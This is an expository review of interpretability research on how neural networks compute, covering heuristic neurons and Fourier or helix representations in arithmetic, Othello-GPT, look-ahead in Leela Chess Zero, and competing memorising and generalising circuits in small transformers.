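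Language models seem to recall facts in a similar way. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads raised the logits of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others raised the logits of many countries, regardless of the landmark. Both groups raised the logit of "Italy".

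Some of these heads also fired when they weren't relevant. With the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raised the logit of "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues suggest that such mistakes do little harm, because softmax gives almost all of the probability to an answer whose total logit is much higher than the others.

### Removing the rules

If the labels are right, removing all the neurons labelled with one rule should mainly affect the sums that fit that rule. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 sums that fitted it and 100 that didn't, all of which the model had answered correctly, and set the activations of the rule's neurons to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the sums that fitted the rule, and generally fell less on the others.

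They give two reasons why accuracy didn't fall further. Some neurons don't fire on every sum that fits their rule. Each sum also fits several rules, so when one type of rule is missing, the others still raise the logit of the correct answer.

In another experiment, the researchers therefore removed several types of rule at once. For each sum, they listed the rules that fitted its operands and its correct answer, then removed the neurons that matched those rules best. In all four models, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules didn't fit the sum. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

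This comparison is a fairly easy test of the theory, because neurons whose rules don't fit a sum should be mostly inactive on it, and setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing. A harder test would remove neurons that are just as active on the sum but whose labels don't fit it. Still, the experiment shows that these simple labels can predict which neurons matter for a particular sum.

### Why some answers are wrong

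Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the model's mistakes. Either too few rules apply to some sums, or enough rules apply but raise the correct answer's logit too little. They compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones. The sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower for those sums, which supports the second.

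The evidence that weak support for the correct answer causes mistakes is limited, because the difference was small and the comparison considered only the correct answer. A model can also make a mistake because its rules raise a wrong answer too much. In the illustration, if the range rule covered 160 to 190, 158 would score 10 and 188 would score 15, so the model would answer 188.

Naganna and colleagues studied arithmetic problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. In multiplication, for example, Llama-3-8B answered 97% of problems correctly as Python code, but only 75% as bare arithmetic and 65% as word problems. When the model solved a problem as code or a word problem but failed it as bare arithmetic, they copied the activations of the shared heuristic neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of at most about 50 neurons per layer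 corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying those of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

They conclude that the model uses the same neurons in each format and fails when those neurons have the wrong activations. But the copied activations came from a run that had already computed the answer, so they may have carried the answer over. The experiment shows that these neurons can determine the answer, but not what went wrong in the failed run.

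A model that adds up simple cues should make the most errors when the cues conflict. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested this with questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, where 110 cm has the larger number but 1.2 m has the larger unit. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models did well when one quantity was much larger and poorly when the two were close.

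Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would favour one answer when comparing two metric lengths that were close. Which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76% of the variation, while the true difference between the lengths explained only 2%. If the model had converted both lengths to the same unit and compared them accurately, its preference would have followed the true difference much more closely.

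### How the rules develop during training

A model might first learn to do arithmetic another way and develop its rules later. Nikankin and colleagues looked for signs of this in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved during training. They examined the model every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The copy from step 23,000 was the earliest that did reasonably well at arithmetic.

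The neurons that followed a rule at the end of training took it on gradually. Earlier copies of the model also contained heuristic neurons that later lost their roles, but the neurons that kept their roles until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution to performance in those copies.

Nikankin and colleagues also repeated the experiment that removes neurons separately for each sum. In every copy, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. On their project page, they conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely to have existed at any of these stages.

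This finding doesn't cover the first 23,000 steps, when the model might have used a different, less effective method. Also, even the final Pythia model got only 4% of subtractions and 30% of additions right, so its development may not be typical of models that are good at arithmetic. Llama3-8B would be a better test, but the researchers chose Pythia because its intermediate copies were available.

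### Human categories and long tokens

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves, based on patterns that people can recognise. The 9% of neurons without a label also affected the answers, and may follow rules that no one has thought to look for. Someone who looked for periodic waves instead of ranges and remainders might also describe some of the other 91% differently.

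The findings may also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Llama 3 writes "158" as a single token, so it needs information about all three digits at once. A model that writes one digit at a time needs only the "1" at first. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found evidence of this in Gemma 2 9B, which writes single digits. When the model was about to write the hundreds digit, many neurons were sensitive to the hundreds and some to the tens, but none to the units.

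Column addition requires carrying whenever a column adds up to ten or more. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that carries are difficult even for advanced models. It also questions whether the circuits found so far show how models really add, since carrying is an essential part of addition. The four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied are also much weaker than the best current ones, which can write out long calculations instead of answering in a single step.

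### Neurons that can't answer alone

Heuristic neurons clearly fail the scope test because each one handles only a fragment of the task. Each is active on only some sums. A direct heuristic raises the logits of a group of numbers without distinguishing between them, and an indirect heuristic may not raise the logit of any plausible answer.

The heuristics also fail on separability. Together they give complete answers, but only with the help of the attention heads that bring the operands to the equals sign. A single neuron's output is too vague to serve as a prediction, and this is also true outside arithmetic. When Geva and colleagues ran their model on ordinary text, a layer's top prediction matched none of its individual neurons' top predictions in at least 68% of cases.

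A heuristic neuron's influence on an answer is its activation multiplied by the logit that its value vector gives that answer. The activation depends on the current sum, and gradient descent shapes all the neurons' value vectors together. Neither works like a posterior weight, because a neuron that raises the logit of a wrong answer on one sum will have just as much influence the next time that sum comes up, unless further training changes the model.

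The independence of these rules is harder to judge. If one type of rule is removed, the others can partly make up for it, as in an ensemble whose members make different mistakes. But the neurons were all trained on the same loss, and some rely on features from earlier neurons. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristic neurons are parts of larger circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. If so, a neuron that responds to even results and one that responds to results ending in 8 could both belong to the units circuit, and a fault there could affect both.

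## Are the small rules separate, or parts of one algorithm?

A neuron that raises the logits of even numbers could be a separate rule or one part of a general method for addition. The labels that Nikankin and colleagues gave the neurons fit both readings. A network can gain or lose a separate rule without much effect on the others, but the parts of a single method work only together, which would make them look even less like members of an ensemble.

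### Local rules on an Othello board

Othello-GPT is one of the best-studied candidates for a pure bag of rules. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small GPT-style model, with eight layers and 25 million parameters, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They wanted to know whether such a model only memorises surface statistics or also represents the process behind the sequences. The model's only input is a list of moves, such as C3, C4, D5. Yet simple classifiers can determine from its activations whether each square is empty and, if not, whose piece is on it. Editing the activations so that the classifiers output a different board also changes the model's predicted moves to match that board.

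In Othello, a player who places a piece captures any straight line of opposing pieces between it and another of the player's own. The network seems to track the board piecemeal, rather than updating it after every move as an ordinary program would. The undated note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one rule. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts its internal board towards "theirs" on B4, C4 and D4. A neuron in the second layer makes the shift, and a neuron in the first layer blocks it when B4 is empty. The rule doesn't check who holds B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires by mistake, and later layers correct the board. The rule also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

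The network seems to choose legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that make some move legal. In the second half of the network, 610 neurons each detect, almost without error, a group of patterns that make one particular move legal. Such neurons in three layers cover about 75% of all the patterns. Removing one from the middle layers lowers the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so no single detector there matters much. Removing one from the last layer raises the probability by 15%, so these neurons normally lower the probability of their moves. This is probably because the training games consisted of random legal moves, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

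The researchers who counted these neurons guessed that Othello-GPT is a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm. Rules that are probably right, applied all at once and corrected afterwards, may be close to the best that the network's design allows. A game can last 60 moves, so eight layers can't update the board one move at a time. The early layers also can't use the finished boards from earlier positions, because the network completes those boards only in later layers. A task that takes fewer steps to solve could produce something quite different.

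The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* extends the idea to neural networks in general. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data, and proposes that networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. As the post notes, a large enough bag can reproduce any computation, so some versions of the hypothesis cannot be refuted. The testable claim is that people will be able to understand the pieces. Even search and planning count as heuristics under this definition if the network builds them out of simple steps. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with networks containing algorithms, and the disagreement is over how closely the pieces fit together.

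### Waves that single out one number

Work on addition offers the clearest case for a compact method. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the 48-layer GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, and the model got 99.7% of new sums right. They then examined how each layer changed the logits of all possible answers.

For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", many layers raised the scores of numbers near the answer, 108. Others raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a given number. One feed-forward layer, for example, raised the even numbers. These contributions look like waves when plotted against the possible answers. A wave that repeats every two numbers separates even from odd, one that repeats every ten picks out a last digit, and a long wave gives the rough size.

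Suppose four waves of equal height all peak at 108 and have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A wave with period T adds cos(2πd/T) to the logit of a number that differs from 108 by d.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 107 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 106 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
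| 58 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The fast waves easily separate 108 from its neighbours, which the slow wave can barely tell apart. The slow wave has to deal with 98 and 118. (It can't separate 108 from 8 or 208, so the model also needs something slower.)

To check that the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs. They removed either the slow waves, with periods above about ten, or the fast ones. Accuracy then fell as follows:

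| Waves removed | From attention layers | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The kinds of mistake also matched the theory. Without slow waves in the feed-forward layers, the model tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6. Neither group of waves can do the task alone, so they aren't two separate, complete ways of adding.

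The waves seem to come from the model's earlier training on ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues trained the same design from scratch on addition alone, and it reached 94.4% accuracy without developing the fast waves. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached only 54%, but with fixed number embeddings taken from a model trained on text, it reached 100% in all five runs. A shared representation of numbers apparently makes a precise method much easier to learn.

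### Adding angles on a helix

The waves describe what the layers add to the logits. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed a method that could produce these waves. They studied sums of numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that each model represents a number as if on several clock faces at once.

On a dial with ten hours, adding one turns the hand by 36 degrees. The number 36 ends in 6, so its hand points to 216 degrees, and the hand for 59 points to 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. This shows that 36 + 59 ends in 5 without any carrying. The models use dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours, together with a straight line on which larger numbers lie further out. Going around a circle while moving along a line traces a *helix*, a shape like a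 spiral staircase.

A network stores the position of each hand as a cosine and a sine. It could add two angles with the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

For 216 and 324 degrees, this is about (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59) = −1, the cosine of 180 degrees. Researchers call this method the *Clock algorithm*. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

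They tested the representation by patching: they took the model's hidden state for the first number in one sum, reduced it to its fitted position on the helix (nine coordinates), and put that into a run on another sum. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the first sum's answer by 7.2 on average. Patching in the complete hidden state raised it by 8.3, and a polynomial description with nine terms raised it by only 3.1. The result was similar when they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

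The evidence for the Clock algorithm is weaker than the evidence for the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step in which the network multiplies the cosines and sines, and the identity above is their guess about how the network adds. The helix of the sum also explained less in Llama than in the other two models. They concede that the Clock algorithm could be "one method of an ensemble". On some other tasks, such as whole-number division, the helix did worse than a generic summary of the hidden state.

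### The same neurons for numbers and months

In a follow-up, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six places round it.

The researchers showed this by moving activity between the two kinds of problem. When they copied the internal sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the sum from the months question into an arithmetic problem, it answered 14, and sometimes 114. The answer 114 fits the wave picture, because 14 and 114 occupy the same place on every dial with up to 100 hours.

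In one crucial layer, addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the dial with the same period. No single neuron in a group gives the answer, but the neurons push in different directions on the dial and their sum points to the right place.

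### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 production model from Anthropic, adds numbers in a way that falls between separate rules and a single algorithm. For 36 + 59, one pathway adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a sum near 92. A parallel pathway adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and gets a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

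The second pathway works like a memorised table of one-digit sums. Its entry for 6 and 9 is a *feature*, a pattern of activity that researchers can switch on or off. The same feature is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 0 would fall in 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the table supplies the last digit.

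*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) calls this a "bespoke" circuit and contrasts it with the clean digit-by-digit algorithms of small models trained only on arithmetic. But a method can use memorised entries without being a bag of heuristics. Children who learn column addition also memorise the one-digit sums, and their method is general because it includes a procedure for choosing which sum to use. Claude uses the same table for raw sums, citations and astronomical records, so the table is at least a shared part and not a rule for one kind of text. Claude's own explanation doesn't settle the matter, because when someone asked how it had got 95, it described adding the columns and carrying the one, which isn't how the circuit works.

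### Why both descriptions fit the same neurons

A neuron that raises the logits of numbers ending in 8 can be described as following a rule about the last digit, as Nikankin and colleagues would put it, or as contributing a wave with period ten that peaks at 8, as Zhou and colleagues would. Likewise, a range rule could be the crest of a wave with a long period, and an even-number rule is exactly a wave with period two.

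A large enough bag of rules can reproduce any computation, and enough waves can reproduce any pattern of logits over a finite list of numbers. Since a fit with enough waves is mathematically guaranteed, the informative finding about language models is that very few waves are enough, and that their periods suit a base-ten number system.

The typical mistakes also fit both accounts. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is off by exactly ten about 74% of the time. The table of waves predicts this, since 98 scores just below 108. But a bag of rules that gets the last digit right and the size slightly wrong would make the same mistakes.

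The two accounts differ on numbers that don't match the rule. A rule about the last digit treats 107 and 103 alike because neither ends in 8, whereas a wave partly supports 107 and suppresses 103. Nikankin and colleagues based their labels only on each neuron's top-ranked problems, so the labels can't distinguish the two shapes. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the whole curve for the 1% of GPT-J's neurons that mattered most, replacing each neuron's input with a formula made of a straight line and a few waves. The model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. This is good evidence of a common pattern, but some neurons may do something else, since about a quarter of the performance was lost.

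A deeper reason why inspecting neurons one at a time can't settle the question is that a parallel algorithm can be made up of simple local rules. For example, an electronic circuit can add binary numbers quickly by working out all the carries in parallel. One part checks whether both numbers have a 1 in the second column and at least one has a 1 in the third, in which case a carry reaches the fourth. Another part does the same for the next columns along. Each check is much like the rule about A4, B4 and C4 in Othello. Someone who listed the parts would see a bag of rules, but the algorithm is the short recipe that generates them all.

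### Evidence that could separate them

If the rules are parts of one algorithm, a network should handle operands that were absent from its training problems, whereas separate rules should fail outside the cases they cover. Existing tests of addition provide little evidence on this. Zhou and colleagues tested new pairs of numbers, but their training set contained 80% of all pairs, so each number had almost certainly appeared there in other sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark used held-out numbers to test their own formula, not the model's ability to add unfamiliar numbers.

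Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models predict carries by looking only one digit ahead. Take 147 + 255 = 402. A model that writes the hundreds digit first sees 1 + 2 in that column and 4 + 5 = 9 in the next. Whether the 9 becomes 10 and produces a carry depends on the units, which the model doesn't check. When two numbers with random digits are added, the next column totals 9 only 10% of the time, so the shortcut usually works. With three numbers, up to 2 can carry over from the column below, so totals of 8, 9, 18 and 19 are all uncertain, and these come up 20% of the time. The models do much worse on such sums, which suggests that they use a shortcut rather than a complete procedure for addition.

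Structure shared by many neurons is another kind of evidence that the rules are parts of one algorithm. The 28 addition neurons in Llama fall into groups with a few related periods, and the model uses the same neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, researchers have so far mostly found detectors tied to particular squares. These detectors could still be parts of one algorithm, because a network that checks every square at once needs separate copies of each check, as the binary adder does.

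Removing neurons should also help distinguish separate rules from a single algorithm, since damage to one rule should hurt only the cases it covers, while damage to a single algorithm should hurt every case. The results are mixed. When Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell mainly on the sums that fitted it. When Feucht and colleagues removed their 28 neurons, accuracy on addition collapsed. But this doesn't rule out separate rules, because they removed all the groups together, and losing every rule about last digits and sizes at once would also make accuracy collapse.

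Removing a single group of neurons is a better test. Two of the 28 neurons deal with odd and even results, and without them the model shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers. Removing a wave with period two should have that effect on every sum. But the two neurons also look like rules for special cases, because one responds when an even number is added to an odd one, and the other only when both numbers are even.

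For addition, the most plausible answer is a mixture of the two. Many of the neurons are parts of a common scheme for representing numbers, which makes them less independent than "bag of heuristics" suggests, but nobody has shown that the scheme amounts to a complete algorithm. In Othello-GPT, separate rules remain the better guess, though under either interpretation each neuron does only part of the computation.

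### Looking ahead in chess

Rules about the current position can't explain everything a chess-playing network does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally uses a separate program to search through future positions, but the paper tests only its neural network, which picks a move in one pass. The paper cites Veit and colleagues' work on residual networks as a reason to expect a large collection of heuristics.

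They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

Leela handles each square of the board like a token, so the researchers could corrupt the activity on one square at a time. Around the middle of the network, corrupting the square of the third move (h4 in the example) had an effect large enough, on average, to lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most important of the other squares had less than a third of this effect in log odds, excluding the first move's own square and the one that differed in the corrupted position.

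They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Blocking this one connection did far more damage than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. A simple classifier trained on Leela's activations predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and of several lines of play considered at once, though this depended strongly on the position.

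These results rule out the idea that Leela only recognises good-looking moves on the current board, but they don't show that it runs a general search. As *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* points out, the network may have learned many specific patterns that each span several moves. The puzzles also favour look-ahead, because Jenner and colleagues chose ones that are hard to solve without it.

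Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would choose after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were still there, but the late layers favoured safer moves, and 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from safety, it solved 72% of the puzzles. Part of this gain could come from a general bias towards sacrifices, so the experiment doesn't prove that the look-ahead result determined the move.

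Still, the finding suggests that an algorithm and a set of heuristics can contribute to the same output, and that the heuristics can outweigh a correct calculation. In 97% of these puzzles, the part of Leela that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. The network contained the information needed to choose better, but nothing in that forward pass used it to adjust the balance between look-ahead and caution.

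### Many passes can do what one cannot

All of these experiments examine single forward passes on short inputs. A model that writes out its reasoning runs a new pass for every token and can read what it has written. It can add 147 and 255 by writing that 7 + 5 makes 12, noting the carried 1, and moving to the next column. Each pass then needs only a small table of single-digit sums and the last few steps. Even if every pass were a bag of heuristics, the sequence of passes could follow a general procedure for adding numbers of any length that fits in the model's context.

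## Do complete rival solutions coexist inside one network?

A single heuristic neuron can't solve an arithmetic problem, but a large group of components might form a complete solution, and one network could contain several such groups. For example, one group might recall answers from the training data while another computes them. The network would then hold complete, competing hypotheses, as a Bayesian mixture does. The best evidence for this comes from small transformers trained on simple prediction tasks, while most of the evidence against it comes from experiments on networks' internal components.

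### Two ways to predict the next ball

For *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on three tasks, the simplest of which involves urns of coloured balls. Before training, they created a fixed set of urns, each with its own random mix of colours. Each training sequence consisted of balls drawn from one urn, and the model had to predict the colour of each ball from the earlier ones. The sequences did not label the urn, so the model had to infer its contents from the balls already drawn, an ability called *in-context learning*.

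Two strategies work well for this task. The *memorising predictor* is a Bayesian mixture with one member for each training urn, and it shifts weight towards the urns that best fit the balls seen so far. It is the best possible strategy if every sequence comes from a training urn. The *generalising predictor* assumes that the urn could contain any mix of colours. It counts how often each colour has come up, adds one imaginary ball of each colour and predicts from the totals. This is the best possible strategy if every sequence comes from a new urn.

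Suppose there are only two colours and two training urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 30%. The two predictors then give these probabilities that the next ball is red:

| Balls seen so far | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 red | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 2 red, 2 blue | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 5 red, 5 blue | 0.31 | 0.50 |

After three red balls, the memorising predictor already assigns a fairly high probability to the first urn. But if the balls come from a new urn that is half red, it assigns more and more probability to the wrong urn, while the generalising predictor gets the answer right.

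Trained transformers mostly behaved like one predictor or the other. They memorised when there were few urns and generalised when there were many. With an intermediate number, they first generalised and later memorised, so they got worse at handling new urns as training went on.

### A weighted average with three free parameters

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the transformer's output as an average of the two predictors:

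P(next ball) = w × M(next ball) + (1 − w) × G(next ball)

M and G are the probabilities that the memorising and generalising predictors give, and w is the posterior weight of the memorising predictor. The formula for w sets lower loss against greater complexity:

log(w / (1 − w)) = γ × N^(1−α) × (M's advantage in loss) − (M's extra complexity)

N is the amount of training. M's advantage in loss is how much better it predicts sequences from the training urns than G does. M is more complex because it has to store every urn, whereas G needs only a rule for counting. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data with standard software. They raised each compressed size to the power β and took the difference.

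Of the formula's three free parameters, α and γ determine how quickly evidence builds up during training, and β determines how much complexity counts. Evidence grows more slowly here than it would for an ideal Bayesian, where it would grow in proportion to N. If α were 0.5, four times as much training would only double the evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues base this slower growth on the common finding that a network's loss falls as a power law during training.

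Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising predictor. Later, the memorising predictor's lower loss outweighs its complexity. Each additional urn makes the memorising predictor more complex and usually reduces its advantage in loss, so the switch to memorising comes later. According to the formula, the time until the switch should grow faster than the number of urns. It did in the experiments, though the last two measured switches deviated from the predicted curve. Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorised more readily, and a lower β in the formula accounted for this.

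To test the formula, the researchers fitted its three parameters to some combinations of training length and number of urns, taken from 11 training runs. The fitted formula also predicted the transformers' outputs for the other combinations. They repeated this with networks of different widths and sequences of different lengths. In the urn task, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97. In a second task, fitting straight-line relationships, the formula explained 97% of the variation on average.

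These figures are impressive for a formula with three parameters, but they are weaker evidence for a mixture than they seem, because over most of the range one predictor alone describes the transformer well and w is close to 0 or 1. Only the results near the boundary test whether the outputs lie between the two predictors.

The formula also differs from a full Bayesian mixture because w depends on training but not on the current sequence. A full mixture would shift weight to the generalising predictor after a long run of balls that fitted none of the training urns. Wurgaft and colleagues applied the formula only to sequences from training urns, where this difference matters less.

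### Half-learned memorisation looks like a mixture

The larger problem is that Wurgaft and colleagues looked only at the transformers' outputs, not their weights. Suppose a network has seen five red and five blue balls and gives red a probability of 0.45. It may have computed both the memorising answer (0.31) and the generalising answer (0.50), then combined a quarter of the first with three quarters of the second. But it could also have reached 0.45 without computing either.

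Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show how this could happen in the straight-line task. Each sequence contains pairs of x and y that follow a hidden linear rule with some noise, then a final x whose y the model has to predict. Training uses a fixed set of rules. Turnbull and Simon studied *kernel machines*, which adjust the weights on a fixed set of features but can't develop new features, let alone circuits. These machines also generalised first and memorised later.

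They explain this by writing the memorising solution as a sum of polynomial terms. A kernel machine learns the simplest terms first, beginning with the average of all the training rules. The next important term multiplies each example's x by its y, adds up the results and multiplies the total by the new x. With enough examples, that total reveals the slope of any linear rule, including a new one. The model is then close to the generalising solution, which is roughly the memorising solution before the model learns the remaining terms. Those terms pull the model's answer towards the nearest training rule.

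A little algebra shows why such a model could also fit the formula for a weighted average. Call the simple terms g and the remaining terms h, so that the full memorising solution is g + h. A model that has learned g and a fraction c of h outputs

g + c × h = (1 − c) × g + c × (g + h)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the generalising and memorising solutions, yet the model never computes the memorising solution separately. (The match is only approximate, because kernel machines learn the terms in h one after another and not all at the same rate.)

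Turnbull and Simon also tested their account on 12-layer transformers. According to the theory, a model memorises by learning ways in which its training rules deviate from a bell curve. When they removed one such deviation, *kurtosis*, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, the transformer continued to generalise until the end of training. With 30% of the usual kurtosis, it memorised later than a transformer trained on an ordinary random sample. Each transformer was trained on 256 rules, so the number of rules can't explain the difference.

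The theory covers only linear rules with normally distributed inputs, and a separate memorising circuit could also depend on kurtosis, so the experiments don't rule out that transformers contain two solutions. But they show that a switch from generalising to memorising is not evidence of two solutions, and the algebra suggests that a good fit to a weighted average isn't either.

### Looking for the two solutions in the weights

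In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of *Markov chains*. Each chain had ten states, and the probabilities for the next state depended only on the current one. The researchers traced the circuits inside the network by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed.

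Gibson and colleagues found distinct circuits for generalising and memorising. In the best generalising circuit, the first attention layer copies the previous state to each position. The second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves the states that followed them. The best memorising circuit starts the same way, but its first feed-forward layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states. The second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence to form a *task vector*, from which the last feed-forward layer identifies the chain and predicts the next state. When they transplanted a task vector from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, the transformer made predictions as if the sequence came from chain B.

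The memorising circuit is the closest match so far to a Bayesian mixture. Each chain is a whole hypothesis, because it gives a probability for every next state. Tests with linear decoders suggested that the task vector encodes how probable each training chain is, given the sequence so far. One set of parameters therefore represents many hypotheses and weights them by how well they fit the sequence. But the hypotheses don't have separate parts of the network, since the same layers process the sequence and produce the prediction for all of them.

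Memorising and generalising coexist less well. Both circuits use the first attention layer in the same way, but the second layer has to focus on a few matching positions to generalise and spread its attention over the whole sequence to memorise. In the transformers that had switched to memorising, the second layer did little matching, so memorising had largely replaced generalising.

During training, however, the two circuits behave like rivals. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks from different starting points on 94 chains, close to the number at which generalising takes over. Each network either developed the generalising circuit early or still lacked it after 50,000 steps. They explain this as a race in which the circuit that predicts better early on gains influence and receives more of the gradient, which slows the other circuit's learning. When they tested this by slowing the generalising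 circuit's learning, it needed about twice as many chains to take over. When they sped up memorising by giving the network each chain's identity, the number rose tenfold.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that strategies for in-context learning both compete and cooperate during training.

### Subnetworks that compete

The clearest case of rival solutions comes from a much simpler network. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of the numbers at three fixed positions. The network had to learn those positions from 1,000 examples.

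The network soon got every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples suddenly jumped to 100%, a pattern known as *grokking*. From then on, a group of only six or eight neurons could reproduce the network's predictions. The weights of these neurons had grown rapidly just before the jump, while the weights of most others shrank towards zero. Before the jump, the predictions had depended on a much larger and mostly different group of neurons.

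For a while, the network contained two largely separate groups of neurons that competed to determine the output. Merrill and colleagues attribute the small group's eventual win to a penalty on large weights, which becomes the main influence on training once the errors are almost gone. This differs from how a hypothesis wins in a Bayesian mixture. The large group already fitted the training data, and Bayesian updating doesn't change the relative probabilities of two hypotheses that predict the data equally well.

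The network's design also favours separate solutions. It has only one hidden layer, so no hidden neuron receives another's output, and a new solution can't build on features that an old one has computed, as it could in a deeper network.

Deeper networks also show some evidence of rival solutions. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main verb's auxiliary. Given "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", while the second produces the correct question, "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

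Ahuja and colleagues searched for sets of attention heads that would follow each rule with the other heads removed. They found both kinds of subnetwork in the same transformer, and the two continued to coexist during training even though the whole network followed one rule more closely.

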